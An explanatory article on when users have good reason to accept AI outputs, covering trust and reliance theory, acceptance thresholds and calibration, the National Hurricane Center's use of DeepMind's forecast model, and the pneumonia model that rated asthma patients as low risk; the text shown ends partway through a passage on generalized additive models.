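# When users have good reason to accept what an AI system tells them

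## What it means to have good reason to accept an AI output

Philosophers and computer scientists study when a person has good reason to accept an AI system's output, which is a different question from whether the output is correct. For example, a hospital's new program for reading X-rays might correctly mark a patient's wrist as fractured. The doctor has seen no test results for the program and has not looked closely at the image. She accepts the reading because the program has a clean, expensive-looking screen. The patient gets the right treatment, but the doctor would have accepted the errors of a much worse program just as readily if it had the same screen.

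Researchers usually measure correctness by accuracy, the share of a system's outputs that are correct on some set of cases. Accuracy does not capture the doctor's mistake, which lies in how she came to accept the output. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, therefore take as their unit of study the relation between a particular output and a particular user, the person who decides what to do with it. They point out that a user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, or because cues in the interface encourage deference. Counting only correct acceptances does not distinguish between these cases.

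### Acceptance, belief, reliance and trust

Accepting an output means using it as a premise in one's reasoning or action, whether or not one fully believes it. The notion comes from the philosopher L. J. Cohen, who separated acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Cohen treats belief as an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty. Acceptance is voluntary and all or nothing, since a person either uses a proposition as a premise or doesn't. *The premising machine* (Frankish, 2004) quotes Cohen's definition of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p" and stresses that such a policy commits a person to behaving in certain ways. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members cannot help believing or what they choose to accept. A juror might feel sure the defendant is guilty because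 of something she read in a newspaper, but still accept, for the purposes of the verdict, that the prosecution has not proved its case.

Different reasons bear on belief and acceptance. Evidentialism, the traditional view in epistemology, holds that belief should follow only the evidence. Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, treats acceptance as a way of regulating how beliefs affect reasoning and action, and argues that reasons other than evidence can properly affect it. Soter's example is a student whose evidence suggests that his best friend cheated in an exam. Their friendship is no reason to believe that she is innocent, but it can be a reason not to let the belief that she cheated guide how he thinks and acts. With AI outputs, the most important reason of this kind is the harm an error could cause. If an app that is right nine times in ten identifies a mushroom as edible,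 it is sensible to believe that the mushroom is probably edible but still avoid eating it.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, and an observer can see it in behaviour. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to a system or to the people who make it. People often have one without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, notes that a person may have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. It also cites research on people who say they trust a system but do not use it.

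Some philosophers think that talk of trusting AI is confused. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) analyses trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment, which is why a patient can feel betrayed by a physician but hardly by a light bulb. Whether an AI system could ever supply the extra factor is disputed. Either way, users need good reason to rely on an AI system, just as a nurse needs grounds for relying on a thermometer, which has no goodwill.

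Experimenters define failures of reliance by their outcome. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. By these definitions, the doctor with the X-ray did nothing wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept every suggestion from a very accurate system will score well, but they are merely complying and have not shown that they can tell its good advice from its bad.

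### Two senses of justification

Someone who calls a user's acceptance unjustified may mean that the user's evidence does not support it, or that the system does not deserve it. The doctor's acceptance is unjustified only in the first sense, assuming that the program is a good one. Durán and Pozzi describe the opposite case, in which a woman practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients presumably saw the usual signs of a competent doctor and did not know she was unqualified, so their evidence supported their trust even though she did not deserve it. A system can also deserve acceptance before anyone has grounds to accept it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines a system as accurate if it is correct whenever it does answer, and acknowledges that such a system might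 still go untrusted because no existing test or theory can establish its accuracy.

Acceptance is warranted when the user has good grounds for it, given the available evidence and what is at stake. Those grounds should also be related to the system's real quality. The best-known attempt to connect the two is *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), which starts from the idea that a person trusts a system to do something in particular. The paper calls this the contract and insists that anyone who discusses trust in AI should state it. One possible contract is to give correct answers and another is to treat people of different races alike, and a system may fulfill one but not the other. A contract also applies to a particular context. For example, a model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data may do badly on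 samples with unusual features.

On this account, a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A user's trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness. To check this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust before and after changing the system's ability to keep the contract, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with a perfect substitute. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

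The doctor's trust would not change if only the model changed, because it rests on the polished interface, which would stay the same. Jacovi and colleagues use this example and note that well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a good interface is weak evidence of a good model. The doctor could cite that correlation in her defence, but it would not make her trust warranted in the causal sense, even if that trust is never betrayed.

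When applying the test, the timing of the change matters. For a doctor who relies on a published trial, the relevant change is one made before the trial, because it would have altered the results she read. She will not notice if an engineer damages the program the day after publication.

A harder problem is that a system's real merits can cause a user to trust it far too much, as Ferrario and Loi (2022) observe in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They describe a physician who stops checking a medical system's outputs because a new feature lets him see summary statistics about its training data. They class his trust as warranted, because a real feature of the system produced it, but not justified, because those statistics were no reason to stop checking. They compare trust that is justified but not warranted to a Gettier case, in which a person has good evidence for a belief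 that is true only by luck. Their standard requires trust to be both warranted and justified. It is the better standard for a user with a decision to make, because an experimenter with access to the system can run the causal test, but the user has only her evidence to go on.

### What accuracy leaves out

Proposals for what a user needs beyond a good accuracy figure mostly involve three criteria: reasoning that the user can understand, safe handling of uncertainty, and alignment with human values. An accuracy figure does not show why the system gave a particular answer, so a user cannot tell when it was right for a reason that will fail in the next case. It also does not show which answers are likely to be wrong, or what the system in effect aims at or weighs, which may differ from what the user or the people affected have reason to care about.

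The case for including values is strongest where correctness is unclear. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer, in which case accuracy cannot be measured. Even where performance can be measured, people may object to something else. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the expectation that a system works, from moral trust, the expectation that it is ethical and sincere. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly disapprove of their use in strikes, largely because they see them as less moral.

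Karnatak and colleagues offer a rival list of three requirements. The system must make its limits visible when the user is deciding (epistemic humility), let the user inspect and contest the basis of an output (epistemic access), and not discount what some people know because of who they are (resistance to epistemic injustice). Humility is close to the safe handling of uncertainty. Access requires more than an understandable explanation, since the user must also be able to object to it. The third requirement concerns one value among many. They support it with IatroBench, a benchmark that gave AI models the same clinical problems in a patient's words and in a physician's. Across five models, the physician's version got more complete guidance. In one case, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose of medication, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral.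 A check for errors would not flag the referral, because it contains no false statement.

Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three of their conditions are necessary and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. They limit this strong claim mainly to generative systems in high-stakes professional work. It would be implausible for AI in general, since most people have good reason to use a spam filter even though it doesn't explain or contest anything.

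Whether a user needs to understand the reasoning behind an AI output depends on an older dispute about justification. Internalists hold that a person must be able to grasp, on reflection, what makes her belief likely to be true. Externalists deny this. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the leading externalist theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the internalist side, arguing that reflective knowledge explains how human knowledge accumulates and that reliability alone does not. *Beyond transparency* (2025) takes the externalist side, objecting that those who demand transparency make justification depend entirely on examining the algorithm's inner workings. It holds that justification can come from outside the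 algorithm, a position known as computational reliabilism.

Both views have trouble with ordinary cases. An internalist who insists on understanding has to account for patients, who often have good reason to take their doctors' advice but seldom follow the reasoning behind it. Jacovi and colleagues add that an explanation helps only users who already have some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A layperson can read every branch of a small decision tree for an expert task and learn nothing about whether to trust it. An externalist has to decide which process produced the X-ray doctor's belief. She was justified if the process was "believing a reliable program", but not if it was "believing any program with an attractive interface". Reliability alone doesn't determine which description to use.

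In practice the two camps differ less than they seem to. Ferrario and Loi note that an internalist can count test results as reasons, since a user who knows that a system has passed good tests has a reason she can understand, even if she doesn't know how the system works. The two camps still disagree about reliability that nobody has checked. Such reliability is little help to a user who must decide what to do, because she cannot distinguish it from unreliability. Jacovi and colleagues explain that, for tested reliability to help her, the test cases have to resemble the cases she will meet.

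### The acceptance threshold

How good the grounds must be depends on the stakes, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a user gains *B* by accepting an output that is right, loses *C* by accepting one that is wrong, and neither gains nor loses by leaving it alone. If the output has probability *p* of being right, the expected result of accepting it is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is greater than zero when

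*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The quantity on the right is the acceptance threshold. When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.5. When the harm is 19 times the good, so that *B* = 1 and *C* = 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 answers right. System A expresses no doubt about any of its answers. System B flags 20 of its answers as doubtful, and 9 of those are wrong, compared with 1 of the other 80.

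| What the user accepts | Right | Wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers from System A | 90 | 10 | 90 − 190 = −100 |
| Only the 80 unflagged answers from System B | 79 | 1 | 79 − 19 = 60 |
| All 100 answers from System B | 90 | 10 | 90 − 190 = −100 |

With System A, each answer has a 0.90 chance of being right, which is below the threshold, so the user should accept none of them and finish at zero. With System B, an unflagged answer has a chance of 79/80, or about 0.99, and a flagged one has a chance of 11/20, or 0.55, so she should accept only the unflagged answers. Although the systems are equally accurate, only System B gives her good reason to accept some of its answers. The last row shows that the flags don't help a user who ignores them.

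System B's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than System A's does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity and measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A system that cannot separate them scores 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1. With ties counted as half, System A scores 0.5 and System B about 0.89. Metacognitive sensitivity is different from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and frequency. Of the claims to which a calibrated system gives 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are true. System A could be perfectly calibrated while attaching "90 per cent" to every answer, so it would be a mistake to describe System B as better calibrated.

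Li and Steyvers tested whether the difference matters to people. In each of 100 rounds, their 110 participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and said which colour was most common. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with a confidence score and could revise their own. Four of the assistants were right 66 per cent of the time and differed only in sensitivity. With sensitivities of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, participants' final accuracy was 67, 69, 73 and 78 per cent respectively. A fifth assistant had a sensitivity of 0.99 but was right only 55 per cent of the time, about as often as participants were without help. Participants who worked with it also reached 78 per cent.

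Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after every round, so they could learn how informative the assistant's confidence was. A lawyer or patient seldom gets feedback so quickly, and without it may not be able to tell an informative confidence score from an uninformative one. The payoffs in the experiment were also symmetrical, unlike those in the example above. Still, the result with the fifth assistant is a reason not to rank systems by accuracy alone.

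The simple threshold assumes that a user can reject an output and give no answer, but often she has to give one. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate* (2020) models this situation. The user either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem herself, which takes time and effort *λ* and gives the right answer with probability *a*. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one carries a penalty of *β*, whoever produces it, then accepting is better when the recommendation's chance of being right exceeds *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). The threshold therefore depends on the user's own accuracy, so the same output, with the same evidence behind it, can be acceptable to one user and not to another. If the penalty is still 19 and *λ* is 1, an expert who is right 98 per cent of the time has a threshold of 0.93 and should do the work herself rather than accept System A's answers. A colleague who is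 right 90 per cent of the time has a threshold of 0.85 and should accept them.

None of these formulas gives the value of *p*. The example supplied the frequencies, but a real user has to estimate them, and personal experience is a weaker guide than it feels. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time will produce 20 correct answers in a row about one time in eight. A user would need to see 59 correct answers without an error to rule out a success rate below 95 per cent at the one-in-twenty level that statisticians commonly use. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when people's reliance on a system grows faster than their grounds for it. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about how reliance develops, without measurements, but the arithmetic supports it. Each satisfactory answer makes the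 next one easier to accept, and serious errors may be too rare to correct the habit before one does harm.

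## Hurricane forecasts accepted on their track record

Anyone can check a weather forecast against the outcome within days, so forecasters do not have to rely on personal impressions of how often a system is right. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, adopted an AI model because it did well in such comparisons. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says it first used AI models operationally in late June 2025. In 2026 the Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a research institute that works with the Center, attributes this change to the model's performance in the 2025 season.

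Forecasters accepted the model without being able to follow its reasoning. Traditional "dynamical" models solve equations for the movement and heat of the atmosphere, whereas DeepMind's model learned from past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own".

### How the model produces a probability

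*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts its state six hours after the second. The program feeds each prediction back into the network until the forecast covers 15 days. Each description contains 84 values, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for every point on a grid with a spacing of about 28 kilometres. The version for cyclones also learned from records of nearly 5,000 storms, so it predicts a storm's position and strength as well as the surrounding weather.

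Observations of the atmosphere are incomplete, and small differences can grow into large ones, so a single track would not show how uncertain the forecast is. The program therefore runs the network many times. At every step of every run, it draws 32 random numbers that slightly alter the network's calculations. It uses the same 32 numbers across the whole globe, which keeps the altered weather consistent between neighboring places. Training on limited data could also have produced a somewhat different network, so DeepMind trained four networks separately and takes an equal number of runs from each.

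Forecasters call the set of runs an ensemble and get a probability from it by counting. If 300 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a harbour, the forecast chance of those winds is 30 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the system produced 50 runs at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The increase matters most for rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1 in 200 chance will be missing from more than three-quarters of 50-run ensembles, but will appear about five times in a typical ensemble of 1,000.

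These counts describe simulations. The harbour master has good reason to accept the 30 per cent only if the model is calibrated, and checking that requires comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

### The model's record

Google DeepMind published its own results in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its model gained more than a day of lead time over earlier models, so its three-day forecasts were about as good as their two-day forecasts. The company says this equals roughly a decade of progress at the usual rate.

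The Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours. After the season, its analysts reconstruct the storm's path and measure how far each forecast missed. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the official forecasts on the same occasions. The table gives the average error in a storm's forecast position in 2025, in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

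| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day error was 18 per cent smaller than the official one, but at five days the official forecast was slightly better. The Center judges such errors against those of a simple statistical model that uses only the behaviour of past storms and the motion of the present one. At three days, that model's error averaged 293.5 nautical miles; DeepMind's was 77 per cent smaller and the official forecast's was 72 per cent smaller. Forecasts of intensity, the strength of a storm's winds, were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, but in the Pacific the official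 ones were better at every lead time.

The model's advantage on track grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, cites figures Franklin compiled through 6 September. The model's track errors at five days were up to 30 per cent lower than the Center's, while its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the Center's. A month later, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the main physics-based ensembles forecast landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model forecast the timing to within a few hours.

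The people who keep these scores are not entirely independent of DeepMind, since Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin are among the co-authors of the *Nature* paper. Measuring the distance between a forecast and a storm leaves little room for favouritism, but a separate test is still useful. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, compared WeatherNext 2, a close relative of the cyclone model, with the leading European physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90 per cent of the storms, DeepMind's model gave more probability to the places where the storm went.

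### How to score a probability

A forecast probability is harder to check than a forecast position, because a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of a hurricane may have been right even if none comes. Forecasters therefore use a reliability diagram. They group past forecasts by stated probability, work out how often the event happened in each group, and plot those frequencies against the probabilities. If the forecasts were calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

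The Center publishes such diagrams for its own estimates of whether a storm will form. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that in most groups the probabilities closely matched how often storms formed, although some were a little too low. Human forecasters made those estimates. The evidence for DeepMind's ensembles is less favourable. In a calibrated ensemble, the observed value is equally likely to take any rank among the runs, from lowest to highest. Chalumeau and colleagues checked the ranks and found calibration errors.

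A forecaster, like System A in the earlier example, can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell one case from another. Suppose 100 storms approach a harbour and 30 of them bring hurricane-force winds. One forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance every time. Her colleague gives a 60 per cent chance for 40 of the storms, and 24 of those bring the winds. He gives a 10 per cent chance for the other 60, and 6 of those do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are much more useful because they show which storms are more likely to bring hurricane-force winds.

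The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average of (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores 0.21, and her colleague scores 0.15.

The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or play down a risk. If a forecaster believes that the chance of a hurricane is 0.3 and announces *q*, her expected score is

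0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.3)².

The last term is zero only when she announces 0.3, the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Scoring her by the plain error, |*q* − *o*|, would reward her for announcing that there is no risk at all.

| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
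| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

DeepMind built a relative of the Brier score into the model's training. For a quantity such as wind speed, one can take the Brier score for every possible threshold ("at most 20 knots", "at most 21 knots" and so on) and add them up. The total, in the limit of ever finer steps, is the continuous ranked probability score. Alet and colleagues estimate it in training by having the network make two predictions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, of an outcome *y*. The penalty is

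½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|.

The subtraction rewards the network for varying its predictions. Without it, the network would score best by making the same middle-of-the-range prediction in every run, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. This training pushes the model towards well-calibrated probabilities on the storms it learns from, but the calibration errors show that it cannot guarantee them on new storms.

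### One forecast for a port and a household

A calibrated probability can serve people with different stakes. A port might be able to close and move its ships for $400,000, preventing $1 million of damage if hurricane-force winds came. A household nearby might be able to put up shutters for $200, preventing $4,000 of damage. Each should prepare when the probability of those winds exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the damage it would prevent. This ratio is the acceptance threshold for the warning, and it is 0.4 for the port and 0.05 for the household. If the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of the winds, the household should put up its shutters and the port should stay open.

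When the chance of a hurricane is 30 per cent, a household may have good reason to prepare while a port has good reason to stay open. A forecaster who said only "prepare" or "don't prepare" would give one of them bad advice. If a cautious forecaster raised the 30 per cent to 50, the household would not be harmed, because it would have prepared anyway, but the port would close. Over 100 such forecasts, the port would spend $40 million to prevent $30 million of damage.

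### Reliability in place of understanding

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter to its result. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he adds that a process is essentially opaque to her if she could not know them all, given the kind of creature she is. A physics-based hurricane model is opaque by his definition, because a forecaster can read its equations but cannot follow all the calculations. DeepMind's model has no equations of the weather to read. Google DeepMind released the code and the trained networks in August 2026, but says it is an open question how the model predicts intensity so well on such a coarse grid.

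Goldman's reliabilism implies that a user can still be justified in accepting the forecast, because the process behind it usually gives good results. His theory is about true beliefs, but no single storm can confirm or refute a probability of 30 per cent, so good scores over many storms have to be used in place of truth. *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) also covers processes that start from other beliefs, as inference does. These need only be conditionally reliable, which means that they usually yield true beliefs when the beliefs they start from are true. The hurricane model is similar, since it starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that other systems derive from observations. If those observations are poor, the model's past success is a weaker reason to accept its forecast.

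Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version of reliabilism for computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their computational reliabilism names four sources of evidence that a system is reliable, all of which are available for the hurricane model:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program computes what its designers intended, and validation that its results match the world. Alet and colleagues settled their design with data up to 2022 and then tested it on 2023.
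- **Robustness analysis.** This checks whether results survive small changes in a model's inputs or assumptions. The evidence here is mixed. Lowry describes how the model's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, at first jumped about erratically, even though they had the smallest errors overall.
- **A history of successes and failures.** This is the strongest evidence for the hurricane model.
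- **Expert knowledge.** The Center's specialists decide which models best capture a given storm. Brown told the news agency AFP, whose report eNCA republished, that an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to determine the storm's current structure.

The theory gives no rule for weighing these sources when they conflict, as they did over Lowell. The model's history was a reason to follow each new forecast, while its erratic behaviour was a reason to wait. According to Lowry, the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials cannot plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. A record of track errors cannot settle that judgement about what people need. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an opaque system's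 result but cannot by itself justify acting on it.

### Where the record runs out

A record supports a new forecast only if the new case resembles the old ones in ways that matter, and someone has to judge which ways those are. Success at predicting a storm's track is little evidence of skill at predicting its intensity. Lowry notes that the AI model from the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, was about as good as DeepMind's on track in 2025, but worse than simple climatology on intensity. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second learned system that corrects the first by predicting its errors. WeatherNext 2 has a milder form of the same weakness. Chalumeau and colleagues found that it locates the strongest winds well but tends to underestimate their speed. They tested it only on known storms, so their results do not show how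 often it predicts storms that never form.

The "cone" on the Center's public maps shows how hard it is to choose the right comparison. The Center sizes the cone's circles to contain two-thirds of its official track errors from the previous five years. In 2026, the three-day circle for every Atlantic storm has a radius of 95 nautical miles, however uncertain the storm's course is. Forecasters can use an ensemble to distinguish steady storms from uncertain ones, but the more closely they match past cases to the present storm, the fewer cases they have to check the ensemble against.

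The samples are small. The five-day comparison for the Atlantic in 2025 used 59 forecasts, but many were for the same storm a few hours apart, so they count as far fewer than 59 independent trials. The most dangerous storms are rare. The Atlantic had three hurricanes of Category 5, the highest class, in 2025, and only one season on record had more.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, and removed all storms of Category 3 and above from the data for one of them. The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Versions trained on strong storms from other oceans did better. DeepMind's model was trained on intense storms from around the world, and it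 helped the Center warn Jamaica almost three days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would arrive at Category 5. The greatest concern is therefore storms stronger than any on record. Forecasters cannot dismiss this concern, because climate scientists expect a larger share of cyclones to be intense as the planet warms. If forecasters keep scoring the model, they would notice a decline in its performance, but only after some forecasts had failed.

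New versions of the model raise a similar problem, because the track record comes from forecasts made by earlier versions. By September 2026, DeepMind was running a newer version, WeatherNext 3, experimentally. Lowry reports that the weather company HurriLab found almost no difference in accuracy between the current versions' forecasts of Isaias, but that is only one storm. A better test is to run a new version on many past storms that were not in its training data.

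Finally, a user may not know the record at all. In his classic 1980 objection to reliabilism, Laurence BonJour imagines a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he seems irrational to believe it. A man who comes across DeepMind's tracks online, without knowing who made them or how earlier ones turned out, is in much the same position. His neighbour, who follows the Center's warnings, may not know any error figures either. But she knows that the warnings come from a public service whose job is to forecast hurricanes and whose failures make the news, and this is evidence that they are reliable. It gives her good grounds for accepting the Center's forecast, which he lacks for DeepMind's, even in a season when DeepMind's turns out to be more accurate.

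## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Some early medical programs gave doctors a different reason to accept their advice by showing the reasoning behind it. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics. It applied if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the user to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is trying to apply. Three facts about the organism are already established, and under this rule, if the infection began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. The user can then type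 HOW to find out where one of the three facts came from. In one case, the user had entered it earlier. These explanations were faithful, because the rules on the screen were the ones the program had used.

However, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account of the project, acknowledges that MYCIN's rules left out the medical knowledge explaining why a conclusion followed from its conditions. In a formal evaluation, MYCIN's advice was still about as good as that of infectious disease experts, but the program never entered routine use.

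In the 1990s, a Pittsburgh project tried programs that learned from hospital records instead of from specialists. One rule the programs learned has become the standard example of why someone should inspect a model before doctors use it.

### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

Pneumonia put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987. Many of them might have recovered at home, more cheaply and comfortably, if doctors had known which patients could safely stay there. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would survive. They included logistic regression (a standard statistical method), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules.

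The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died there. The researchers had 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature, blood chemistry and chest X-ray findings. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. This held-out test checks whether the patterns a model has learned also hold for patients it has not seen.

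Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure of success. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives results for many versions of the rule learner. The most accurate version classified 90 per cent of the test patients correctly, but it did so by calling almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. Another version weighted a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. It was right only 45 per cent of the time, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients it called low risk died, which met the 1 per cent death rate the project's doctors were prepared to accept.

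Cooper and colleagues therefore looked at how many patients died among those a model predicted would survive. Of the roughly 30 per cent of patients each model rated as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5 per cent died. By this measure all eight models performed about equally well, and all seemed good enough to help a doctor decide which patients to send home.

### The rule about asthma

Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, returned to it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that the rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the rule looked like a mistake. But according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors told the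 researchers that it was probably a true pattern in the data.

Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC measures how well a model separates patients who died from those who survived, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as metacognitive sensitivity. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

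The team nevertheless judged the networks too risky for a trial on patients and chose logistic regression. It could have corrected how the networks handled asthma, for example by retraining them without asthma patients. But the researchers were worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

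Nobody showed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues infer it from the rule learner, which had learned it. The inference is plausible, since the pattern was in the data and logistic regression had picked it up too. Unlike the networks, the logistic regression model represented the pattern as a negative weight on asthma, which anyone could see and change.

### Why the held-out test could not reveal the fault

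The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care. Those with asthma therefore also died less often than expected, so the model's low estimates counted as correct in the test.

Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die if they go to intensive care and 20 per cent die if they stay at home. The death rate in the hospital records is 5 per cent. The table compares two predictions by Brier score, where lower is better.

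| Predicted risk for asthma patients | Expected Brier score on hospital records | What happens if doctors rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.0475 | They send the patients home, and 20 per cent die |
| 20 per cent | 0.0700 | They admit the patients, and 5 per cent die |

The more dangerous prediction scores better and is perfectly calibrated for patients in hospital. A million more records from the same hospitals would only reduce the uncertainty in the model's 5 per cent estimate.

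The records show how often patients like this one die under the usual care, but the doctor needs to know how often they would die if she sent them home. This problem doesn't arise with hurricanes, because a forecast does not change a storm's path, whereas a decision about treatment changes the outcome that the model is supposed to predict.

Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that their data contained only hospital patients, so using the model to send people home meant assuming that low-risk patients would do no worse there than in hospital. They planned to check this assumption with data that included people treated at home.

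Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls a model with the asthma pattern good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and for that purpose the low risk estimate is correct. In the terms used by Jacovi and colleagues, the two uses are separate contracts, and the model meets only the insurer's.

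### A model that a doctor can read

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as a neural network that was still possible to read and correct. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. If *p* is the patient's probability of dying, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆).

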